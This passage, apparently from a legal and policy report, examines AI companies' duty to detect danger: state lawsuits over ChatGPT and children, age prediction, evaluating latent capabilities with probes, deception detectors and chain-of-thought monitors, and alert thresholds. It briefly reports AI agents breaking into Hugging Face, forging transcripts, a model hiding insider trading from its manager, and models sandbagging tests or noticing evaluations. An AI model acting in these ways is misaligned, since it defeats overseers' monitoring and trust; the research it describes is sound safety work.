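The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states also accuse OpenAI of gathering and using children's data without valid consent, and of doing too little to find out which users were children. Montana bases part of its case on its privacy law. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes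 discourages them from telling their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

On this theory, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying it did not know a user was a child, because the states object to its failure to find out. The states would still need a law that required OpenAI to find out. Many state consumer-protection laws forbid unfair practices, often defined as practices that cause substantial injury consumers cannot reasonably avoid and whose benefits do not outweigh that injury. A state could argue that children are poorly placed to protect their own data and that OpenAI had the means to identify many of them.

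OpenAI could reply that Congress has already chosen a standard. COPPA bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with it. In *Jones v. Google* (2022) the Ninth Circuit allowed state-law claims over conduct that COPPA itself prohibits, but a claim about children whose ages OpenAI did not know would go further than COPPA. This may be the hardest obstacle for the data claim, at least for children under 13, but it is less of a problem for the deception claim. The complaints allege that the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app were part of a false appearance of safety, and the states can challenge a misleading rating without proving that OpenAI knew any particular child's age.

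Fortune points out that all the allegations may date from before OpenAI introduced its teen version in August, though the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack and that no system can be perfect. The states can still ask why OpenAI had no age prediction before January 2026. The Reddit experiment shows that researchers knew in 2023 that models could estimate age from text, but guessing the ages of 520 people is much easier than running a reliable system for hundreds of millions.

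The day before the eight states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. On 17 November Oregon also began a $2.035 billion case, accusing the company of endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*).

### Privacy, adult users and mistakes

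A company that checks whether users are children must examine adults too. Zhang and colleagues warn that inferring a sensitive attribute from indirect language puts privacy at risk and can be misused. They recommend that companies not take high-stakes automated actions based on the inference alone, and that they offer human review and an appeal in uncertain cases.

Supporters of a duty to look can answer that the chatbot already processes every message and may already be estimating the user's age. But storing that estimate as a label on the account is more intrusive than forming it only while writing a reply, because a hacker could steal the label or a court could order the company to hand it over. The states' suits contain a similar tension, since they object both to OpenAI's collection of children's data and to its failure to find out which users were children, which usually requires more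 data.

As a compromise, a company can estimate a user's age only when there is a good reason. Zhang and colleagues use a separate rule to decide when to check, and a passing mention of school or family is not enough. The first version of the rule caught about 72% of the requests that warranted a check, and a revised version caught 86%. Limiting checks therefore protects some privacy but misses some children, because the age classifier never runs on their requests.

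Some adults mistakenly placed in teen mode are already complaining that verifying their age invades their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. OpenAI promised in January that such users would "always" have a fast, simple way to restore full access with a selfie. By late November, according to its help page, the availability of verification varied by account, although adults could verify at any time if an updated prediction had moved them into the teen version.

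Persona, an outside company, handles the age check and may ask for a selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. An adult who doesn't want software to guess her age can therefore stop it only by giving another company her selfie, her ID or both.

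In the United States, the Constitution also protects adults' access to lawful speech. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that Texas could require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages even though this burdens adults, but that ruling concerned material that states may keep from children. Children may lawfully read most of what people ask chatbots for, so a law requiring an ID for every conversation would be harder to defend.

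Some protections don't depend on knowing a user's age. Fernway could stop its chatbot from explaining suicide methods to all users, which would protect Maya even if its model estimated her age as 40. Age matters more for rules that would be unreasonable for adults, such as a ban on romantic fiction or alerts to parents. With a content filter, mistaking a child for an adult is usually more harmful than the reverse, because the child may see something dangerous, while an adult only loses some features until she proves her age. That favors a low threshold for treating a user as a child. But OpenAI's original plan for users under 18 also included possibly involving law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress, so police could be sent to the home of a 30-year-old whom the system had mistaken for a teenager.

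## How could an evaluator show that a system has a safety capability?

When a claimant argues that an AI company could have detected a danger, someone has to show that its system had that ability. If the capability was latent, that person is usually an outsider who tests the model after the harm, such as an expert hired by the claimant, a regulator or an independent research group. The evaluator first has to decide what would count as having the capability.

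### What it means to have a capability

Fernway's chatbot gave a suicidal man an ordinary, friendly reply. This does not show that the underlying model was unable to recognize the danger, because nobody had set the model up to look for it. A doctor who chats with a stranger at a party without mentioning his yellow skin may still be able to diagnose jaundice.

Philosophers have often analyzed human abilities in terms of what a person would succeed at if she tried. This idea adapts well to AI. A model has a capability if, under some setup, such as a particular prompt, it reliably succeeds at the task when it tries.

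A model "tries" in this sense if performing the task is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions. An evaluator can test this by changing the input. Suppose she asks Fernway's model whether a user who writes "On Friday I'm ending it all" is at risk of suicide, and it answers yes. The answer should change if the message becomes "On Friday I'm ending my subscription," but not if she only corrects a typo. If the model answers yes every time, it is not assessing risk, and its first answer was right by coincidence.

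Even a large test may not rule out coincidences like this. If every at-risk message in the test contains the word "die" and none of the others does, a model that only looks for that word will get a perfect score, but it will later flag a message about a phone battery that is about to die. A model may also have memorized the test cases. The Raine family's complaint quotes many of Adam's messages and describes his death, so the training data of a model trained after its publication may include both. If that model identifies him as suicidal, it may only be recalling the case rather than judging the messages.

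An evaluator needs many cases to show that a system can do something reliably. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar cases. A single failure does not show that a capability is missing, since the cause may be an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answer. A single success is equally weak evidence that the capability is present. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance across a range of questions and prompts to be well above a baseline, and to remain so when the wording changes slightly. So the family could not prove their case by showing that the model flagged the man's last message once.

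For a court, the phrase "some way of setting it up" is too broad, because it includes elaborate prompts written with hindsight. To decide what Fernway should have done, a court should consider only setups that a competent engineer could have found at the time with reasonable effort. If no such setup would have worked, Fernway could have used the capability only in principle.

The model and the product can also have different capabilities. ChatGPT's model recognized Adam's noose, but by the family's account the product had no safeguard that acted on this. Company tests often cover only one of the two. OpenAI states that it tested GPT-5.5 Instant, one of its chat models, without the safeguards the product adds. Such results are good evidence of how the model behaves, but an evaluator needs to test the whole product to find out what protection users had.

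### Evidence from logs, prompts and further training

An evaluator can draw on five main kinds of evidence, which require very different degrees of access.

| Evidence | Access needed | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and scores from the time | The company's records | The system produced a warning on a known date |
| Prompting the model as a classifier | Permission to send messages to the same version of the model | The model can do the task when someone asks it to |
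| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, or a training service run by its developer | A modest amount of training would have produced a working detector |
| Probing | The model's internal activity | Information about the danger is present inside the model |
| A pilot on real traffic | The live system and users' conversations | The detector works on real users now |

Logs are usually the strongest evidence for a claim about a past death, and probes are the weakest. A pilot measures accuracy most realistically but provides less evidence about the past because it happens afterwards.

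If the logs contain a high score for the man's message, an evaluator knows the system could produce one. An evaluator can also replay old logs through a detector that was not running at the time. OpenAI did this after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It now has a monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI reported that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

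This admission concerns the monitor OpenAI was using when it wrote the report. If the company improved the monitor after July, as it may have, the replay does not show that OpenAI could have caught the agents at the time. An evaluator would want to run the July version, if there was one, and count its false alarms on harmless tests.

The logs may also be unreliable. Henry adds that METR, an independent evaluator, found small forgeries in about 7% of the agents' transcripts it examined and could not rule out having missed better ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends this kind of monitoring but acknowledges that it misses some misbehavior.

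Without useful logs, the simplest test is to give the model a conversation and ask how likely the user is to be in danger. An outsider can do this cheaply if the developer still offers the same version. Choosing the prompt fairly is harder. The evaluator could ask ten engineers who haven't seen the case to spend an hour each writing a prompt, then report all ten results. If nine of the prompts work well, Fernway would have found the capability almost as soon as it looked, but if only one does, Fernway could easily have tried and failed.

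A good result from prompting is stronger evidence than a bad one, because a bad result may be due to a poor prompt, and models sometimes perform below their ability on tests. Even good prompts can leave a lot of room for improvement, as Zhang and colleagues found when they made their age-detection model quote and check its evidence.

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on examples of one task, can bring out an ability that prompting does not reveal, but it can also create an ability the model lacked. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which a prompt or a direct change to the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which the model acquires only through training.

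The amount of training needed helps show whether a model already had an ability or learned it during the training. If 50 labeled messages raise the model's accuracy from 60% to 95%, it probably had most of the ability already, but if it takes 50,000, the model probably learned the task from them. The evaluator can check by training a much weaker model on the same messages. If that model improves just as much, the improvement came from the messages.

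A family whose expert had to teach the model the task could no longer claim that Fernway already had the capability and did not use it. They may still have a case, but they would have to argue that Fernway should have built a detector and show that this was a feasible alternative design.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe looks for information inside the model instead of in its answers. As a model reads a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The evaluator records one of these lists, h, for thousands of messages that people have labeled as dangerous or safe. She then trains a small classifier on the lists, which often takes this form:

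Probability of danger = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups, without changing the model. The product w·h is the sum of each number in the list times its weight. If the probe then classifies new messages correctly, the model's activity contained information about the danger.

This does not show that the model used the information. A recording of a patient's cough may contain enough detail for a doctor to diagnose pneumonia, but the recorder cannot diagnose anything. Language models are especially likely to carry unused information, because they are trained to predict text of every kind, and almost any detail about a writer might help with some prediction.

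The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's activity. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which each word had an arbitrary label, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label.

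A simple linear probe and a more flexible one both identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. On the meaningless labels, the flexible probe scored about 93% and the linear one about 71%. The flexible probe's 97% was much weaker evidence about the language model, because that probe could learn even meaningless labels.

An evaluator could adapt this to Fernway by giving each user a random label, training a probe on some of each user's messages and testing it on the rest. A high score would mean that a probe can recognize individual users by their style, so its success at detecting danger might come from recognizing the same few suicidal users. The evaluator should also train a classifier on the words alone. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the model's internal activity has added nothing.

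To find out whether the model uses the information, the evaluator has to intervene. She can remove the part of h that the probe relies on and let the model continue. If w has length 1, the altered list is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

An evaluator can test whether a model uses the information that a user is suicidal by removing the part of the model's internal activity that carries it. If the model then treats the user like anyone else, it was probably using that information. If its replies don't change, either it was not using the information or it has another copy elsewhere. The evaluator should also remove a random part of the same size, to check whether any damage to the activity would change the replies.

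A model may not use all the information that can be read from its internal activity. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical information from a language model and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. How accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model depended on it. By contrast, when Yida Chen and colleagues altered a chatbot's internal estimate of a user's age, its answers changed. In a preliminary post in *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic researchers report that the connections from a feature (a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to some concept) to later parts of the network help predict whether altering that feature will steer the model.

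Whether this matters legally depends on what the family claims. If they say that the chatbot recognized the man's despair and continued anyway, they need evidence from interventions. If they say only that Fernway could have detected his despair, a working probe may be enough, because Fernway could have used it to trigger an alert even if the information never affected the chatbot's replies. The family would still have to show that engineers knew how to build such a probe at the time.

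Access is usually the main obstacle. Anyone can probe a model with public weights, but outsiders need the developer's permission to probe a closed one. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR could not even send questions to the main model involved, and was told by OpenAI that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either, according to Henry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators working at the company access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. With that access, an evaluator could run tests of this kind before anyone was hurt.

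### A pilot on real traffic

In a pilot, the company runs the detector on real conversations for a few weeks. It can record the scores without changing what users see. The pilot tests the detector on the slang, jokes and half-finished sentences that artificial tests tend to leave out, and shows how many alerts reviewers would receive.

Reviewers can count false alarms fairly easily by reading the flagged conversations, but missed cases are much harder to find. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in danger and the detector finds half of them. Reviewers who picked unflagged users at random and read their conversations would have to check about 20,000 users, on average, to find one missed case. They can find missed cases with less reading if they read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold and adjust the totals to account for this. But they would probably still miss a person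 whose conversation scored near zero, as Adam's photograph did.

A silent pilot also raises an ethical problem. If a reviewer reads that someone plans to die on Friday, Fernway has actual knowledge of the danger. The reviewer can hardly withhold help to protect the experiment, so somebody must be ready to respond. Any response changes what happens to the people the detector finds, so Fernway can no longer learn from their outcomes what would have happened without it. Fernway could instead run the detector on old conversations, but it would usually have to find out what became of those users, which would further intrude on their privacy.

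### Detecting deception

Deception by the model itself is a particularly hard capability to demonstrate. To establish that a model lied, an evaluator has to show that its statement was false and that it had the truth available. Otherwise, the model may have made a mistake.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, with an average accuracy of 71% to 83% depending on the model. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this approach in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that probes trained on simple sentences failed to generalize to versions containing "not." A probe that had learned to recognize truth should have worked on those versions too, so these probes had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training sentences.

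Later probes did much better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. One set of training examples came from the model's activity when it was told to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probes in situations including one where the model, acting as a stock trader, hid insider trading from its manager.

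They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999. When they set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. They still did not consider this good enough for a robust defense. A 1% false alarm rate is high for a busy chatbot that rarely lies, and the researchers had chosen situations where they could be fairly sure the model was being deceptive.

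*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, tested detectors on a wider range of responses, using more than 70,000 honest and dishonest examples from four models. Existing methods consistently missed some kinds of lies, especially those a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. A probe would be most useful for those lies, because a reviewer with the transcript could catch many of the others.

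Companies increasingly want such methods anyway. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors that read only a model's text may miss more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's newer methods translate internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without writing that down.

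The method can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation, so it could eventually help find latent capabilities that nobody thought to test for. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward descriptions faithful to the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and a court should expect the same of an expert who presents such a description as evidence of what a model detected.

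According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team reported in December 2026 that tools of this kind form the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A claimant suing another developer could cite this as proof that such monitoring is feasible. The developer could reply that one company's use of a method does not make it standard, and that even Anthropic doesn't rely on it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports this reply, describing many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. On this evidence, a developer would find it hard to defend ignoring such methods altogether in risky uses, but failing to catch a particular lie is weak evidence that the developer was at fault.

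### Why GPT-4o scored both 100% and 73.5%

A test's design can affect the result as much as the model does. Edelson PC, the Raine family's law firm, cites two results from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a report of the company's safety tests. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% when testers sent single prompts asking for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in conversations with several rounds of messages.

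The lawyers argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single prompts while designing it for long conversations. If so, the perfect score was a poor guide to the product's safety, because Adam sent thousands of messages. A company that chooses a test unlike the way people use its product will struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect different results in actual use.

But the figures measure how safely a model responds, though the lawyers describe them in the complaint as success rates for "identifying" this kind of content. In later system cards, OpenAI explains that the main measure in its tests of this type is whether the model avoided an answer that broke the company's rules. A model can pass by replying blandly to someone whose despair it has not recognized, or fail despite recognizing the danger, as ChatGPT apparently did with Adam's photograph. GPT-4o's ability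 to detect danger could therefore have been higher or lower than its 73.5% score.

The drop may have more than one cause. OpenAI describes its newer tests as representative of challenging examples from real use, so the conversations were probably harder as well as longer. To isolate the effect of length, an evaluator could place the same message at the start of a conversation, after ten rounds and after a hundred. OpenAI also warns that the error rates in these tests do not represent average use, so a score of 73.5% on difficult cases does not mean that a quarter of ordinary conversations about self-harm go wrong.

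OpenAI has since added tests that simulate extended conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. These tests are closer to Adam's situation, but a simulated user may give up or change the subject sooner than a real person would.

### How much a test result proves

Even a well-designed test measures performance only on a sample. If a detector makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, its measured error rate is 3%, but the sample may have been unusually easy. Perrier, whose score for corporate knowledge depends on error rates, uses a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality to allow for this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

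true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of cases and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. With 1,000 cases, the margin is √(3.00 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.039. The true error rate is therefore at most about 6.9%, more than double the measured rate.

Hoeffding's inequality makes few assumptions, so it gives a cautious upper limit on the error rate. Perrier mentions the Wilson interval as an alternative, which suits errors that can be counted and usually gives a tighter limit when they are rare. This table shows both upper limits at 95% confidence for a measured error rate of 3%.

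| Cases tested | Errors | Hoeffding limit | Wilson limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 4.2% | 3.3% |

Even a model that passes all 100 prompts in a test could have a true failure rate of about 3%.

These limits hold only if the cases are independent and come from the same population as the users in question. A thousand messages from 20 people give much less information than a thousand from different people. Perrier recommends keeping related cases together when dividing data, so that nobody's messages appear in both the training and test sets. No formula can correct for using the wrong population, such as testing on adults' essays to predict performance on teenagers' chats.

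The guarantee also fails if an evaluator tries many prompts and reports only the best, because that prompt may have done well by chance. To correct for comparing 20 prompts on the same 1,000 cases, she can replace ln(1/δ) with ln(20/δ), which raises the Hoeffding limit for the best one from 6.9% to about 8.5%. A cleaner solution is to choose the prompt on one set of cases and measure its errors on another.

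A detector can have a low overall error rate and still make the errors that matter most. If 30 of the 1,000 users are in danger, a program that never flags anyone also has a 3% error rate. The evaluator must therefore report missed cases and false alarms separately. The limit on the miss rate depends on how many people in the test were really in danger. If the detector misses 10 out of 100 such people, the Wilson limit is about 16%, however many safe conversations the test includes.

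These calculations matter in court because, as Perrier points out, American federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence. But a family suing for negligence has to prove only that its claims are more likely true than not, so a judge who required 95% confidence that the detector would have worked would be asking too much.

### A protocol for evaluators

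An evaluator can make her results much harder to dismiss by writing down her method and giving it to both sides before she runs any tests. The method should cover at least four things.

1. **The date and the model version.** Products change quickly under the same name. OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 from 15 August and 3 October 2025. On self-harm instructions, the share of acceptable answers rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, and on a new mental health test it rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. The company created the mental health test after the August launch and ran it on the older version in retrospect, so the low score does not show what OpenAI knew in August. Newer versions are not always safer, either. On OpenAI's standard self-harm test, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 93.6% and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 87.8%. The evaluator therefore needs the version that was running on the day of the harm, with its original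 instructions and settings, and should use only prompts and techniques that were available then. Claimants should ask early for an order to preserve all of this, because a developer may retire a model long before trial.

2. **Realistic cases.** The test should include long conversations, people who hint at their plans, and people who only sound as if they are in danger, such as novelists and nursing students. The evaluator can treat the dead man's conversation like a suspect in a police lineup, by placing it among several hundred others from the same period. Whoever writes the prompts should not know which one is his. She should cut off each conversation at the last moment when help could have arrived, so that the model never sees a message that came too late to matter.

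3. **Errors at stated thresholds.** She should choose the thresholds in advance and report both kinds of error at each. For example, she might report that at a threshold of 0.8 the detector missed 18 of 100 people in danger and flagged 9 of 900 others. The Wilson limits would be about 25% for missed cases and 1.7% for false alarms. A result in this form lets a court see what Fernway would have gained and lost at a setting it could really have chosen, which an AUROC of 0.96 does not.

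4. **The cost of use.** She should estimate the computing power, the engineering time and the number of alerts that people would have to read. Having a large model reread every conversation after each new message can take as much computation as running the chatbot. A probe can reuse activity that the chatbot has already produced. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie and colleagues found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models set up as monitors, with roughly a million times less computation. But a cheaper detector doesn't reduce the number of conversations that reviewers must read, so the evaluator should estimate alerts from the base rate among real users, not from the share of dangerous cases in her test.

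## What does it cost to act on everything a system can detect?

An accurate detector can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert, because the danger it is built to detect is so rare. Whether a company can still use it depends on what happens after an alert, because a mistaken arrest does far more harm than a mistaken helpline message.

### Why most alerts are wrong

If a chatbot had 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT has, and one in 10 million were planning an attack, there would be 120 attackers. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would produce 108 true alarms and about 1.2 million false ones each week, so only about one flag in 11,000 would be right. If the mistakes fell on different people each week, the classifier would flag about 5% of harmless users, or about 60 million people, at least once within a year.

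The general formula is:

Share of flags that are right = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Here the catch rate is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of everyone else that it flags.

Signs of suicidal planning are far more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is 15 times the rate assumed earlier for Fernway, but it includes people who are not close to acting. The table assumes a cruder classifier for suicide than for attacks, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

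| | Planned attack | Suicidal planning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10 million | 0.15% |
| Users concerned | 120 | 1.8 million |
| True alarms per week | 108 | 1.62 million |
| False alarms per week | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| Flags that are right | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 8 |
| False alarm rate needed for half the flags to be right | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 740 |

The suicide classifier wrongly flags ten times as many people, but each of its flags is more than a thousand times as likely to be right. Engineers might plausibly reach a false alarm rate of one in 740. They could hardly even confirm a rate of one in 11 million. To be 95% confident of it, they would have to run a classifier on about 33 million harmless users without a false alarm.

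OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. It also warns that its estimates of rare events are sensitive to how it measures them. For example, if it had simply counted the flags from the suicide classifier in the table, it would have put the rate at 1.1% instead of 0.15%.

Each additional danger a company checks for adds false alarms. Suppose Fernway ran 20 classifiers, for fraud, domestic abuse, gambling addiction and so on, and each wrongly flagged 1% of unaffected users per week. If their errors were independent, about 18% of users with none of these problems would be flagged at least once in any given week.

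### What human review adds

A company can have people check the flags before it does anything drastic. At five minutes each, the 1.2 million attack flags would take 100,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 2,500 reviewers. If the reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, they would pass on about 12,000 harmless users and 97 attackers. If a second team of investigators did equally well, 120 harmless users and 87 attackers would remain, so about two in five cases would be real.

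That might be good enough to justify calling the police, but the company would have missed 33 of the 120 attackers. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because some of the text that fools the software, such as a realistic threat from a crime novel, can fool them too.

The base-rate argument is therefore a good defense for ignoring an automated flag that no one has reviewed, but a much weaker one once trained people have read the conversation. OpenAI employees had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats and closed her account, so the company can't defend itself by pointing to the millions of harmless users its software might flag. It would need to show how often its reviewers have been wrong about cases that looked as serious as hers.

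### Responses from cheap to severe

Let p be the chance that a flag is right, B the benefit of responding to a real case, and C the harm of responding to a false alarm. Like the Hand formula, this compares expected gains and losses. Responding is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a helpline message does 49 times as much good in a real case as it does harm in a false one, at least one flag in 50 must be right for the good to match the harm. For police visits, the share rises to three in four if a needless visit does three times as much harm as a justified one does good. The figures below are rough judgments, not measurements, and someone who cared more about privacy would set several of them higher.

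| Response | What a false alarm does to the user | Flags that should be right |
|---|---|---|
| More careful reply | Makes an answer slower or less detailed | Hardly any |
| Helpline number | Causes brief annoyance | 1 in 50 |
| Review by trained staff | Lets a stranger read a private conversation | 1 in 20 |
| Ending the chat | Interrupts legitimate work, or leaves a distressed person alone | 1 in 4 |
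| Closing the account, or alerting a parent or chosen contact | Cuts off a service, or reveals a secret | 1 in 2 |
| Calling the police | Can lead to a search, an arrest or an injury | 3 in 4 |

One in eight of the suicide classifier's flags is correct, which is good enough for the first three responses but not for the others. A flag from the attack classifier justifies only a more careful reply, such as one that leaves out practical details about weapons.

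Acting on the attack classifier's raw flags would send police to about 11,000 harmless people for each attacker they found. If one needless visit in 1,000 seriously injured someone, that would be 11 serious injuries per attacker found. The visits would also take officers away from other emergencies. These harms are a reason not to set the required accuracy very low, even if preventing a massacre is valuable enough to justify an enormous B.

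OpenAI already uses most of these responses. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes how the company began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently. OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries," which carry signs of risk from one chat into later ones. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats. That suggests the summaries do little to worsen those chats for ordinary users, though it doesn't show how people in distress feel about them.

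Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced more cautious answers when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, and new measures, including ending the conversation, when someone fixates on seriously harming another person. OpenAI is also limiting details about past mass attacks for every user, which requires no detection. Its steps against people who seek sexual images of children are a warning, a temporary suspension and permanent removal (EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*).

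Fernway's shelved tool replaced the chatbot's reply with a helpline number and also alerted a reviewer. Fernway might say it shelved the tool because it produced too many alerts for reviewers to read, but that excuse is weaker because Fernway could still have turned on the helpline message without the alerts. The family should therefore ask why Fernway rejected each response, not just why it rejected the tool.

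A response that is easy to provide does not always help the user. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to users in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. A company that chose a reply some experts would have criticized was therefore not necessarily careless, but disagreement among experts is a poor excuse for giving the reply no thought.

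### Meta's 95% rule

A company that sets a threshold decides whether its mistakes will mainly harm the people it flags or their potential victims, and its own revenue can influence the decision. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents about scam advertisements at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). The documents showed that Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. Meta let likely scammers below that threshold keep advertising but charged them more.

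If the software's probabilities were accurate, the formula for p justifies the threshold only if C is 19 times B, meaning that wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting 19 scammers continue. A wrongful ban can badly damage a small business, but the business can appeal, whereas people who lose their savings to a scammer seldom get them back. The ratio is hard to justify by counting only the harm to advertisers and users. It is easier to explain if Meta also counted its own revenue, because every ban removes a paying customer, honest or not.

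According to other documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The documents also indicate that Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some of the biggest spenders could get more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

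There is a case for charging suspected scammers more, which is itself a graded response. A scammer who has to pay more reaches fewer people, and Stone said that tests showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in revenue. But Meta also earned more from each scam ad it sold, and the higher price did not warn the people who saw the ad. A company that uses a fraud score to set prices would also struggle to argue that it did not know what the score meant.

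Developers of chatbots have to set thresholds too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the content's severity. It says the company was adjusting its thresholds. As with Meta, a court would want to know why the original thresholds were chosen. Fernway could defend a threshold of 0.95 if a lower one would have overwhelmed its reviewers and delayed help for the most urgent cases. That threshold would look much worse if emails showed that Fernway chose it because users who saw helpline messages were canceling their subscriptions.

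### When the company calls the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff assess flagged conversations and that OpenAI notifies the police when the risk to others is imminent and credible. So OpenAI evidently screens out nearly all of its flags before contacting the police.

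The total does not show how many referrals were justified or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing any particular figures. Without the outcomes of the referrals, nobody outside the company can check whether its flags meet a standard such as three in four.

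One referral appears to have been justified. A 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Local police visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of his threatening messages to her. The screenshots gave the police evidence from outside the chat that he was dangerous. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

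A case in Brazil is less clear. Rijo reports that police arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. OpenAI linked to a news report of this case to support its claim that referrals help disrupt violent plots, but if the lawyer is right, an innocent man was detained for almost two months.

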